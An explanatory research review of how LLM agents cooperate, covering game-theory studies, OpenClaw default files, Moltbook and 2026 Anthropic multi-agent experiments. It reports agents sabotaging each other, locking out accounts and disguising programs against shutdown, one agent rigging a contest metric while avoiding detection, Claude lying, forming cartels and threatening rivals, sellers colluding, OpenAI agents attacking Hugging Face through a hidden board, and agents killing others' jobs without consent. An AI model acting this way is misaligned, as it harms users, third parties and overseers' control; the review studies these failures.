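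The reminders may have caused some of the original effect. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote in one game that it had received a "SEVENTH reminder" of the rules and its opponent, and that this emphasized competition. In a few other rounds, it wrote that a human might be repeating the rules to make it reconsider.

When four real copies of a model played one another, the effect of telling them so changed direction again for one model. Claude Sonnet 4 with the group-minded instruction contributed up to nearly 2.5 points more when told that the others were copies. GPT-4o showed no significant change. Telling agents that they share a model is therefore an unreliable way to make them cooperate. Actual similarity may have a different effect. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports that cooperation rises when similar models interact.

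### When cooperation takes more than one choice

All these games give players the cooperative option, but negotiators have to find it by working out what the other side values and where each side can compromise. *Explicit Cooperation Shapes Human-Like Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* describes role-played negotiations in which each side has a fallback if the talks fail. Agents without explicit instructions to cooperate had a success rate 50–80% lower than agents with them, and 50–60% lower than people in earlier studies. Giving the agents personality traits had inconsistent effects.

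If instructed agents reached a deal in 80% of negotiations, for example, a rate 50–80% lower would be between 16% and 40%. That is a large effect for an instruction many principals would think too obvious to write down. It also suggests that a high cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma does little to predict how a model will negotiate. Similarly, Affonso found that models that cooperated more in his own set of games did not demand a smaller share when bargaining with other models.

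Dispositions can also change as agents copy one another. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes used the donor game, in which one agent can give up resources so that another gains more than the donor loses. The two may never meet again, but the donor can still benefit if giving earns it a good reputation and others give to agents with good reputations. The game runs for many generations, and successful strategies are passed to new agents. Runs of the same model diverged depending on how the agents behaved early on, much as early leads that arose by chance decided which option De Marzo's groups settled on. A few trial runs may therefore mislead a designer about where a population will end up.

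Which disposition spreads also depends on which other agents an agent is compared with. Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from their mixed groups to simulate a population in which agents copy higher earners. Within a group, an agent that contributes less always earns more than its companions. When the population was a single group of six, copying therefore favoured Qwen3-235B, which often stopped contributing in the last round. At a 90% risk of loss, these populations met the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models picked at random. When the population was 30 agents spread over many groups, copying favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk, because it almost always gave exactly the equal share and its groups kept their savings.

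### How much small games can show

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that testing models on the prisoner's dilemma again is unlikely to help much. Simple games may not generalise to real settings, and results from complicated ones are hard to interpret. Current models respond strongly to framing, and they have probably met the classic games in their training data. They may also recognise a test and behave differently. Perhaps most importantly, a model that pursues its goal incompetently can cooperate by mistake and so look safer than it is.

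The foundation proposes studying properties of agents instead. Researchers would establish how a property affects interactions between agents, and separately measure how strongly a given model has it. The proposed properties include whether an agent keeps commitments even when doing so leaves it worse off, how easily others can exploit it, whether it cooperates better with some partners for irrelevant reasons, and what it assumes about agents it knows nothing about. Testing each property with many tasks would make the results less dependent on one wording or game.

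This is a strong objection to using today's games to predict the behavior of much more advanced agents, but a weaker one when the question is about defaults. Agents built on current models are already in use, and if a sentence in a prompt can change how they treat one another, their operators need to know. Sensitivity to framing is therefore a large part of what we want to measure here, although it would be a nuisance if we were trying to measure a stable trait.

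Small games can also show when a model cooperates by mistake, if they include cases where the right answer is clear. De Melo and colleagues added a game in which cooperating always gives a higher payoff. Older models, including GPT-4o, cooperated only about 60% of the time, so some of their defections in other games were probably errors too. The three newer models cooperated every time. Huynh and colleagues had models play alongside scripted partners, and play was exactly optimal in only 186 of 1,000 games. In all 186, the optimal play was the equal share that most of the models tend to give anyway. This is good evidence that the models share equally out of habit, which the success rate of a group of copies would not have shown.

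These checks don't address the possibility that a model recognizes the test or already knows the game, and either could shift its overall cooperation rate. I would put little weight on a figure like 71.5% as a forecast for a deployed agent. Comparisons that change only one setting are more trustworthy, because familiarity with the game affects both conditions, but they still need to be repeated with several wordings.

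The foundation accepts that simulations can test predictions about agents with known properties, and its proposal fits the stag hunt well. A researcher could first measure the probability a model assigns to an unknown agent hunting the stag. If that probability is below 3/4, a model that maximises its expected payoff should hunt the hare, and the researcher could then run the game to see whether it does.

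## Personality files, operating rules and schedules in deployed agents

A deployed agent's behavior usually depends on both its model's disposition and a set of files that describe its personality, what it may do and when it should wake up. Many of these files come already written. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that first appeared in November 2025, is a convenient example because its default files are public. It runs continuously on a user's computer or a rented server and connects a model of the user's choice to chat apps, email, files and a scheduler.

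### What OpenClaw ships

An OpenClaw agent's configuration is mostly a folder of text files that the software loads into the model's context. Four of these files matter most here, according to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* and its templates.

| File | Purpose | State when shipped |
|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | Personality, tone and boundaries | Filled in |
| AGENTS.md | Operating rules | Filled in, at length |
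| HEARTBEAT.md | Checklist for regular wake-ups | Comments only, as of July 2026 |
| MEMORY.md | Long-term memory | Optional, and left out of the context if it doesn't exist |

OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* opens with the line "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It encourages the agent to have opinions and to disagree. Its advice about others is that the agent should keep private things out of shared spaces and speak as itself in group chats unless the user asks it to post on their behalf. The template doesn't mention other agents.

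The much longer operating rules that OpenClaw shipped in April 2026 didn't either. Under those rules, an agent could read files and search the web freely, but had to ask before it sent an email or posted in public. In group chats it was supposed to stay silent during casual banter "between humans", or when someone had already answered the question. This makes sense for one assistant among several people, but if several assistants receive the same question at once, each may find that nobody has answered yet, and all may reply. The agents that chose 18 identical branch names had a similar problem.

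The memory rules also affect how agents treat one another. Under these rules, an agent should load its long-term memory only in private sessions with its user, so that personal information doesn't leak to strangers. In a shared channel, it still has its notes from that day and the day before. But if it recorded last month that another agent breaks its promises, it may not have that information when they meet again in a group chat. Reciprocity depends on remembering how a partner behaved, so this sensible privacy default could make reciprocity harder.

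Agents can also have different default files even if their users never edited them. Under the April personality file, the agent was "not the user's voice" in group chats, but under the current one it can post on the user's behalf when asked. OpenClaw's setup command restores missing files but doesn't overwrite existing ones, so an agent installed in April may still have the older rule. Agents can change the files too. Under the personality template, an agent is encouraged to update the file as it learns who it is and should tell the user when it does.

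Where the files don't cover other agents, behaviour depends on the model's training. OpenAI publishes the behaviour it aims for in its Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that resolves conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers and users by giving each instruction a level of authority. It also advises agents with underspecified instructions to fill in the missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects in the real world.

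That second principle is relevant to any request that doesn't mention other agents. If Nadia's agent kills Viktor's computing job to make room for hers, the lost job is a side effect that a careful agent would try to avoid. But Viktor hasn't given Nadia's agent any instructions, so ranking instructions by authority doesn't settle how much weight the agent should give his job relative to hers.

### Thirteen agents with different settings

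*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much each part of an agent's configuration matters by running 13 OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents. A scheduler woke each agent about every 20 minutes, for roughly 400 sessions per agent.

The control agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash with the default personality and rules. Four others had a different personality file. Another four had a different model: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Qwen 3.6 Plus. For the remaining four agents, the researchers added operating rules that gave the agent either high or low autonomy, and either kept its memory or wiped it between sessions.

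The researchers measured the average length of posts and comments, question marks per sentence, and contrasting phrases (such as "I disagree" or "however") per sentence. They also counted the communities each agent took part in. The table gives the lowest and highest values in each group of four.

| What varied | Words per message | Questions | Contradictions | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
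| Nothing (control) | 92 | 7.8% | 10.8% | 8 |
| Personality file | 9–261 | 0–23.4% | 3.2–32.7% | 4–9 |
| Model | 96–216 | 0–2.6% | 13.6–20.2% | 1–6 |
| Operating rules | 66–93 | 5.0–18.6% | 4.8–7.0% | 4–11 |

The abstract calls personality the dominant factor, but the paper later concludes that no single factor dominates on every measure. The later conclusion fits the data better. Changing the personality file produced the widest range on the first three measures, but largely because some of the files prescribed the behavior being measured. The agent that averaged nine words was instructed that one precise sentence beats a paragraph and that it should never ask questions. The one that averaged 261 words was instructed that every question deserves a complete answer. The other two personality agents averaged 84 and 122 words, a narrower range than the four models produced. The size of the effect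 depends on which versions the experimenters wrote, as it did with the four sentences around a pre-filled number.

The choice of model seems to have affected how many communities an agent joined, although Wilson and colleagues say it had surprisingly little effect. The agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed in one community, while the control, which had the same default files, took part in eight.

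The wake-up message also differed between groups. It told the control and the personality agents to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", pointed the rules agents to their operating rules, and mentioned neither file to the model agents. All four rules agents used fewer contradictions than the control, although two had been given more freedom and two less. The wake-up message could explain this, since the default personality file encourages disagreement and the rules agents' message didn't mention it.

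An agent called Ghost took part in 11 communities, more than any other agent, although its rules told it to be cautious and not to join new ones without careful consideration. The researchers suggest that wiping its memory stopped it from forming habits, and point out that a cautious agent with a memory joined only four. But of the two high-autonomy agents, the one without a memory joined five communities and the one with a memory joined eight.

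The experiment used one agent per setting and no repeated runs, so it can't separate the effect of a setting from ordinary variation between two agents with identical files. It supports the unsurprising claim that personality files can change an agent's style better than the claim that they matter more than the model. It also provides little evidence about cooperation. Ghost's added rules included treating other agents with caution and not following instructions in their posts, but the researchers didn't measure whether it obeyed.

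### How Moltbook brings agents back

According to OpenClaw's *HEARTBEAT.md template*, OpenClaw doesn't call the model when the periodic checklist contains only comments. In its installation instructions, Moltbook told agents to add an item to this checklist so that, whenever 30 minutes had passed since their last visit, they would fetch a second checklist from Moltbook's server and follow it. A user who agreed once to join had therefore set up recurring visits, and Moltbook could change what visiting agents did by editing the second checklist.

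Many Moltbook accounts never became active. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (Wieczorek, 2026) reports that the site had 2.85 million registered agents on 3 March 2026. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found that only about 121,000 accounts had written posts, in a collection of 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments that ran until 9 March.

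There was plenty of activity, but little of it looked like conversation. Of the authors whose posts received comments, 91.4% never commented in their own threads. In 85.6% of those threads, no comment ever received a reply. Only 3.3% of the links from one agent to another ran in both directions, compared with the 30–60% that the researchers cite for human online communities. (They also cite 22% for Twitter, but that figure concerns who follows whom, not who replies to whom.)

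These figures probably exaggerate the lack of conversation. Moltbook's interface for downloading data left out some replies nested under other comments, which would make threads look flatter and authors look more absent than they were. The researchers collected complete threads for only 7,243 of the roughly 519,000 posts with comments. The gap from human communities is large enough that it may well remain with complete data, but its size is uncertain.

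The median first comment arrived within 55 seconds, which the researchers interpret as a sign of automated, always-on responders. Scheduled visits could produce the same speed, because if 10,000 agents each wake every 30 minutes at random times, about 333 arrive every minute. But some accounts clearly weren't following the schedule. The most active one had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions, which looks more like a script than an agent working through a checklist.

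#### Why visits say little about motive

An agent whose checklist includes visiting a social network every half hour would visit just as often if it cared nothing for others, so its visits don't show that it wants company. Its friendly gestures may also come from the checklist. The version that Wilson and colleagues gave their agents included replying to comments, upvoting interesting posts and following any agent whose content they had upvoted several times.

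Choices that the checklist leaves open, such as returning to the same partner when others are equally available, would be better evidence, as would visits that continue after someone removes the schedule. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), OpenClaw agents could use the scheduler freely but rarely used it to pursue goals of their own. They mostly asked people for detailed instructions instead, though faults in the scheduler may have contributed.

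The same applies to the lack of conversation. Moltbook's checklist didn't include a step for checking one's own posts for replies until around 1 March, so an agent's absence from its own thread before then is weak evidence that it was indifferent to the others.

#### What happened when the instructions changed

Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to compare activity before and after six changes. On 5 February, the recommended interval between visits dropped from four hours to 30 minutes. The share of posts that received any comment then fell from 90% to 32%, as posts increased faster than comments. Many new agents were joining at the time, so the shorter interval may not have been the only cause. The change still illustrates how a default can help one agent but not a group. An agent that visits more often than the rest has more chances to be noticed,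 but when all agents visit more often, each post competes with many more.

A default can also come from an example. Every sample post in the archived instructions went to a community called "general", and so did 63.4% of real posts. The examples may have worked like a pre-filled value, but no version of the instructions named a different community, so we can't tell how many posts would have gone to "general" anyway.

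Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits change behaviour, while soft guidance does nothing until it becomes an explicit step in the checklist. Their data support this less well than they suggest. One of their main examples is a rule of 8 February that limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments on their first day. Average first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0, but average posts barely changed, from 3.8 to 3.6, and stayed above the limit of three. All other actions fell from about 29 to 0.4, which is a much larger drop than a limit of 20 comments would explain.

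The redesigned checklist of around 1 March is also a problem for their conclusion. It made replying to activity on one's own posts the first priority, but the share of threads in which the post's author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. After it added a step for upvoting, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the share of posts with one fell slightly. But daily posts fell by 48% after the checklist added advice not to post just because it had been a while. The researchers group this advice with the hard limits, although it is guidance. They had only four days of data after this change, and none of the six comparisons has a control group.

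Some changes to a shared instruction file probably had large effects on the whole platform, but it is hard to predict which changes will have such effects.

### Disagreeable teams

Agents on a team have to finish a task together, unlike agents on a social network. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) gave agents on teams a personality and measured how well they completed three kinds of task. Groups of three wrote software, groups of five developed research ideas, and pairs negotiated the price of a product.

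In the disagreeable condition, the prompt described every agent as "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish" and so on. The agreeable condition used the opposite adjectives, and the baseline had no personality text. For the software and research tasks, a language model judged how many milestones each team reached.

| Model | Software milestones, baseline → disagreeable | Research milestones, baseline → disagreeable | Negotiations that ended in agreement, baseline → disagreeable |
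|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 → 12.4 | 10.5 → 10.8 | 31% → 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.9 → 9.5 | 10.5 → 3.5 | 37% → 1% |
| Grok-3 | 14.4 → 10.9 | 17.0 → 11.8 | 0% at baseline |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10.7 → 8.8 | 9.7 → 5.8 | 18% → 0% |

Disagreeable personalities made agreement almost impossible in negotiations and substantially reduced research output for every model except Claude. In software teams, only Grok-3's decline was statistically significant. The researchers' explanation is that code has to satisfy strict rules even when the agents writing it are rude to each other, while a research idea depends on the discussion that produced it.

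This is plausible, but the finding of "no significant effect" on software comes from only five tasks and doesn't rule out an effect. When disagreeable, GPT-4o teams reached 13% fewer milestones and DeepSeek teams reached 18% fewer. GPT-4o's result is compatible with anything from a slight improvement to a large decline. The paper also gives inconsistent baselines. For example, the baseline for Claude's negotiations is 40% in one table and 31% in another.

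Disagreeable GPT-4o agents seem to have been acting out a hostile character more than maximising a payoff. They moved away from their opening offer in 90% of negotiations, close to the 95% at baseline, but almost never accepted an offer. A seller who refuses every acceptable price earns nothing, so the negotiation result doesn't show what happens when agents pursue their own interests.

The harsh wording causes part of the effect. *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026), a later study of how agents choose partners, avoided adjectives like "cold" and "harsh" for this reason. Keluskar and colleagues also tried a milder description, in which agents were direct, candid, sceptical of consensus and more interested in efficiency than diplomacy. GPT-4o's research teams recovered to 8.9 milestones, but Grok-3's and DeepSeek's stayed well below their baselines. GPT-4o reached agreement in 16% of negotiations,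 up from 1% but still less than half its baseline.

The researchers treat this as a neutral wording of the same trait, but it seems closer to a different and more reasonable personality, because a candid person needn't be selfish. This arguably makes the result more relevant to deployed agents, since few users would ask for an unkind assistant but many might ask for a blunt one. Nobody appears to have tested whether the encouragement to disagree in OpenClaw's default file affects negotiations in a similar way.

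#### Too much agreement?

The experiment found no evidence that very agreeable teams got worse results by settling on the first idea anyone proposed. Agreeable software and research teams did about as well as the baseline, and agreeable negotiators reached more deals. GPT-4o's agreement rate rose from 37% to 71% and Claude's from 31% to 60%. The paper reports only the GPT-4o increase as significant, although the confidence intervals for Claude don't overlap either.

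Communication changed much less in the agreeable condition than in the disagreeable one, probably because developers already train models to be agreeable. The study therefore isn't a strong test of what excessive agreement would do.

In a small pilot that put one disagreeable agent in an otherwise ordinary team, teams with a disagreeable leader reached fewer milestones than ordinary teams in all six combinations of model and task. GPT-4o's research teams came fairly close, at 9.7 compared with 10.5, but fell to 4.2 when the disagreeable agent was in the second position. The researchers still recommend using such an agent as a critic in the lead position, and say that this can match or slightly exceed the baseline. The pilot's results give designers who want criticism in a team no reason to make an agent disagreeable.

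### Instructions with no stopping point

Some failures happen because a setting leaves something out. Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents on two chat servers while twenty researchers spent two weeks looking for weaknesses. In one test, someone who owned neither Ash nor Flux told the two agents to act as relays, each responding to the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question.

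The instruction had no stopping condition, and the exchange went on for at least nine days. Each reply required another, so both agents were following their instructions. They designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, and Flux set up a recurring job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. The conversation used about 60,000 tokens, or fewer than 7,000 a day. That costs little, but the same instruction could be expensive with agents that reply faster, write more or call paid services.

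Another failure came from the way the chat system labelled messages. Flux's own messages appeared with its user ID, and it took them for messages from a second copy of itself running in a separate session. It began posting its source code publicly to compare with the supposed copy's. Ash recognized the mistake but didn't intervene, and Flux worked it out on its own after about six minutes.

A limit on the number of replies, or an expiry date on recurring jobs, would have ended the relay even if neither agent recognised the problem. Better labels might have prevented Flux's confusion. In another test, Ash started two background scripts that would run forever. When a researcher asked what would happen with ten files instead of one, Ash correctly listed the risks, including wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop. But it left both scripts running and offered to build a version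 that could handle more files.

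## Agents sharing a workspace or market without rules for dealing with each other

The relay between Ash and Flux did little harm, but instructions that don't cover other agents can do more damage when several agents share a machine, queue or market. In August 2026, Anthropic published a series of experiments on such situations using its own Claude models. Some rest on hundreds of runs, while others are striking examples from a single run.

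### Three agents with incompatible orders

The three agents described earlier, which had to rewrite one system in three different languages, were copies of the same model. Each had its own virtual machine and didn't initially know about the others. The system was a Python backend on a fourth machine, and the new languages included Rust, Go and TypeScript. Anthropic observed the agents in 120 four-hour runs for each model.

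Only one version of the backend could be in use, so each agent kept finding its work undone. All the models quickly assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose, and they responded with sabotage. Agents locked one another out of accounts, shut down one another's programs automatically, and disguised their own programs to keep them from being shut down.

A run counted as ending by force if one agent locked out the other two, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the test, ended by force or stayed unsettled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours, and Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs.

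That 98% is based on how the runs ended, and some were not peaceful before then. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force and later reversed its actions. A more capable model can also lock other agents out faster, so a late truce may come after much damage.

Many truces look like what a principal would want. The agents apologised in commit messages or text files, removed their harmful code, explained the clash and asked a human to step in. Several Mythos 5 runs also count as truces, but in these the agents settled the conflict themselves with a performance contest between the three languages, which no user had agreed to. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught "metric shopping". The other two agents accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had set.

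#### Did the silence about other agents cause the conflict?

An agent that sees its work vanish without explanation has to guess why. If it guesses sabotage and retaliates, the other agents see unexplained damage too and have reason to make the same guess. The truces fit this explanation, since they often came after agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile.

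But Anthropic reports no comparison group in which the agents knew about one another from the start, so the experiment can't show how much of the conflict arose because they didn't. Their orders would have been incompatible even if every agent had known about them. The agents' initial ignorance of one another also can't explain the differences between models, because it was the same for every model.

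A better test would give some groups compatible orders and others incompatible ones, and tell half the groups of each kind about the other agents. If agents with incompatible orders fought just as much when they were informed as when they weren't, the orders would be the main cause. If uninformed agents fought even when their orders were compatible, not being told about the other agents would be enough to cause fighting.

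Other evidence suggests that knowing about a conflict often isn't enough to prevent harm. *ClashBench* (2026) gives agents tasks that need a resource something else is already using. Agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs under the default condition and in 77.7% of the runs with deliberate interference. They often told the user about the problem but went on resolving it themselves, and described the disruption as temporary or routine. Fuller information might still help, because an agent can recognise that a resource is in use without knowing who is using it or why.

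Agents don't always use sabotage when it is available, either. In *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation in which agents compete for jobs to keep their energy up, an agent could spend 10 units of energy to make a job worthless to everyone. Only one agent did so, four times across all runs. But spoiling a job gave the saboteur no direct gain, whereas an agent in Anthropic's experiment could finish its task only if the others stopped.

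A sentence telling each agent that others may be working on the same system would probably prevent some misunderstandings. It would be more useful with an instruction for when orders clash, such as to stop and ask. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, expects that as training makes agents more eager, subtler mistakes could cause surprising conflicts, even in settings meant to be cooperative.

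### Identical agents and scarce resources

Copies behaved alike in several cases, including the one where 18 of 30 agents chose the same branch name. In a fiction workshop that gave agents no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each make something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

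Whether this similarity helps depends on the task. Shared training and a shared prompt help in the coordination problems from earlier, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on. The 18 agents that chose the same name make up 153 of the 435 possible pairs among the 30 agents. If the task had been to match a partner's name without talking, at least 35% of pairs would have succeeded, even with a practically unlimited number of names to choose from. But branch names have to differ, so at least 17 of those 18 agents needed a new one.

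Anthropic reports an experiment in which agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with background programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million job requests, or about one in 20,500. A single program asking at that rate would make 2.4 million requests in about 22 hours. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs the system could have accepted if the agents had asked less often, so these figures are better evidence of wasted requests than of lost work.

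A simple model shows why identical settings cause trouble here. Suppose that 30 agents share a channel that can take one request per second, and that simultaneous requests all fail. If every agent always sends a request, none gets through. If each sends one with probability *p*, exactly one request arrives with probability

30*p*(1 − *p*)²⁹.

The chance of using the channel successfully is highest when *p* is 1/30, at about 37%. At *p* = 1/2, it is about one in 36 million.

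In this model, the best setting is also identical for all 30 agents. It works because it makes them act differently from one another, in this case by chance. A designer could get the same effect by giving each agent a number and having them take turns. If the agents use random delays, a program should generate them, since delays chosen by copies of one language model can cluster as the branch names did.

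Agents can overuse a shared resource even when each one is careful. *Global Coherence* proves that agents which check only their own spending cannot protect a shared budget. If the budget is 10 and nothing has been spent, two agents can each approve a payment of 6. Each check is correct given the information it uses, but together the agents spend 12. More checks of the same kind don't help, because no agent can see the total. The paper proposes dividing the budget into separate quotas, using locks or reservations, or naming an owner for the budget. Quotas are the simplest, but they waste resources when one agent has some left over and another runs out.

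Communication can help too. In *The Energy Society*, agents that could discuss their plans collided over jobs less often than agents that couldn't, even with half as many jobs available. Fewer agents were still active when jobs were scarce, which probably explains part of the difference.

#### When identical agents divide the work

Anthropic also gave 45 agents the same prompt, a shared forum and 15 open-source projects to search for security flaws. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. Despite their identical starting point, the agents built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

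With Mythos Preview, this group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's findings were outside the directories assigned to the independent agents. Excluding those, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in flaws found per token. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws.

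The group therefore gained mainly from being free to choose where to search. Searching for flaws is an easy task to share, because an agent that misses one doesn't spoil anyone else's search. Still, the result shows that copies of one model can take up different roles when they can see what the others are doing and have room to spread out.

### Sellers that match prices

In a market, similar behaviour can help the agents and hurt their customers. When the sellers in Anthropic's pricing game had a private channel, they began moving towards their price agreement in the first round, though nobody had told them to collude. One of them argued that a price war would only reduce everyone's margin, and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market.

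The game is a version of Bertrand competition, in which sellers of the same product set prices and, in the textbook case, buyers go to the cheapest. In a single round, a rival can profit by undercutting any price above cost, so prices fall to cost. Repeated rounds can keep prices higher because sellers can retaliate. Suppose three sellers pay 10 per unit and buyers want 100 units at any price up to 20. If all three charge 20, each earns about 333 per round. A seller that drops to 19.99 earns 999 once, but if the others respond by cutting their price to 10 for good, it earns nothing afterwards. Over three rounds, it would have earned about as much by keeping its price at 20, and over more rounds it would have earned more. With eight sellers, it would take eight rounds at 20 to match the gain from undercutting, because each seller earns only 125 per round.

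High prices can last this way only if each seller quickly notices when another undercuts it. A public listings board is enough for that, and Anthropic also counts the price matching through the board as collusion. Sellers can therefore still coordinate if a designer removes private messages but leaves prices visible.

However, identical prices don't prove collusion here, because sellers with identical costs that compete fiercely should also end up charging the same price, equal to their cost. How far the price was above their cost of 10 would distinguish collusion from competition, but Anthropic doesn't report this for the version without messages. The explicit agreements in the private channel are much stronger evidence of collusion.

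How readily agents collude also depends on training. Anderson describes how Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition between agents. Anthropic traced this behaviour to business-specific training and to training meant to make the model harder for other agents to exploit. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8. Training an agent to protect its principal from being cheated may also make it act in ways that harm the market.

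### How far to trust another agent

An agent's default level of trust matters whenever it depends on others for information. Anthropic tested this in two ways, and the agents needed to be more trusting in one test and less trusting in the other.

In one test, an agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a situation it couldn't observe. Its only information came from four scripted scouts, who each reported on part of the situation, with some overlap. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. The agent wasn't warned that any scout might be unreliable, but it could have worked this out because false reports eventually contradicted honest ones. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

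The other test is what psychologists call a hidden profile. Four agents discuss a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then vote. The evidence that all four have favours the wrong option, but individual agents also hold facts that together favour the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time over 400 episodes. Groups of the other models did so 17–36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so for most models, the shared evidence misled the group and discussion didn't correct the error.

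More suspicion would help in the first test and more openness in the second. Suppose that an agent accepts any claim that only one participant makes with probability *t*. If the claim is a lie, the agent handles it correctly with probability 1 − *t*, and if it is a decisive truth, with probability *t*. These always add up to 1. With *t* = 0.8, the agent would be right about 80% of the lone truths and 20% of the lone lies, and with *t* = 0.5 it would do no better than chance on either. If a share *s* of such claims are true, its overall accuracy is

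*st* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *t*),

which can never exceed the larger of *s* and 1 − *s*.

An agent can escape this trade-off by making its trust depend on the circumstances. A lying scout contradicts others who can see the same thing, whereas a group member with a private fact usually contradicts nobody, because the others lack the information. In this idealised case, an agent would do well in both tests if it rejected claims that two independent witnesses dispute and took other claims seriously. Mythos 5 had the best results in both tests without a different trust setting for each, which suggests that models can learn something like this.

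A group can fail at a hidden profile for reasons other than trust. A member may never mention its private fact, or may mention it once and drop it when the others seem to agree. If the fact is never mentioned, making the other three more trusting would not help, but telling members to list any facts that others may not have before voting might help.

A tendency to follow other agents can also spread bad behaviour. In 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and used a hidden message board to coordinate. According to Anderson, some agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrating agent contributed to this deference. Anderson cautions that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat,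 so the board may have reinforced their behaviour more than it caused it.

### Roles and a chief executive

Assigned roles might help if missing rules cause many of these problems. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game for the web. One prompt told the agents to form teams and work together. Another specified the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. A third made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it.

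The prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad. They ran at speeds unsuited to people, had baffling interfaces, and were very hard to learn. Anthropic attributes this partly to the models' poor taste in games. If so, game quality is a weak test of how well the agents were organised, because a well-organised team with poor taste will still make a bad game.

The choice of model clearly affected how agents worked together. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents opened 876 and 980 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, but the typical agent mainly kept to files it had written itself. Only Sonnet 5 agents both merged most of their changes and worked extensively on shared files. Anthropic averaged these figures over the three prompts, so they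 don't show whether roles affected merging within any one model.

A title may also matter less than the information that comes with it. The chief executive could assign work, but nothing in the description of the prompt suggests that it had better information about what to prioritise.

### One agent for everyone or one for each person

The agents in Anthropic's groups mostly shared a goal or had directly conflicting goals. In everyday cases, people often want different things but could find a reasonable compromise. Paliskara and colleagues point to new products that create such cases, including a DoorDash tool that lets several people's agents add to one group order. They tested five models in 77 simulated cases of this kind and are releasing 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

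The scenarios belong to four environments. Two appeared earlier, the overnight computing budget and the group orders and bookings. In the merge queue, four people each want a change included in a software release, but the one or two test machines can't check all four changes before the deadline. In the clinic, 17 to 52 callers contact a fully booked practice, and some need to be seen urgently. An urgent case counts as a success if the patient gets an appointment in time and the routine patient who loses that slot is rebooked.

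The table compares results for a single agent that serves everyone and for a team of separate agents that can message one another. The first two rows give the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible, and the others give success rates.

| Environment | Opus 5: one agent | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: one agent | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
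| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, all facts in one call | 83% | 71% | 89% | 85% |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |
| Group orders, special request honoured | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

The single agent did better in every row, and the other models showed the same pattern. *CooperBench* (2026) had a similar result with older models. In over 600 programming tasks, when two agents each built one feature, their success rate was about 30% lower than when one agent built both.

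The clinic comparison slightly favours the single agent, because Paliskara and colleagues kept only scenarios in which a single Sonnet 5 agent could reach 80% during development. Sharing one agent would also be difficult or undesirable when the principals keep secrets from each other. The gap therefore measures what separate agents lose in these environments, and does not imply that they should be merged.

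#### What went wrong

In the computing environment, many agents did nothing. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6-sol agents took at least one action, but in teams of sixteen only 10% and 25% did. Larger teams also spent more on jobs that never finished. GPT and Qwen agents killed or shrank others' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 agents and zero for Opus 5 agents.

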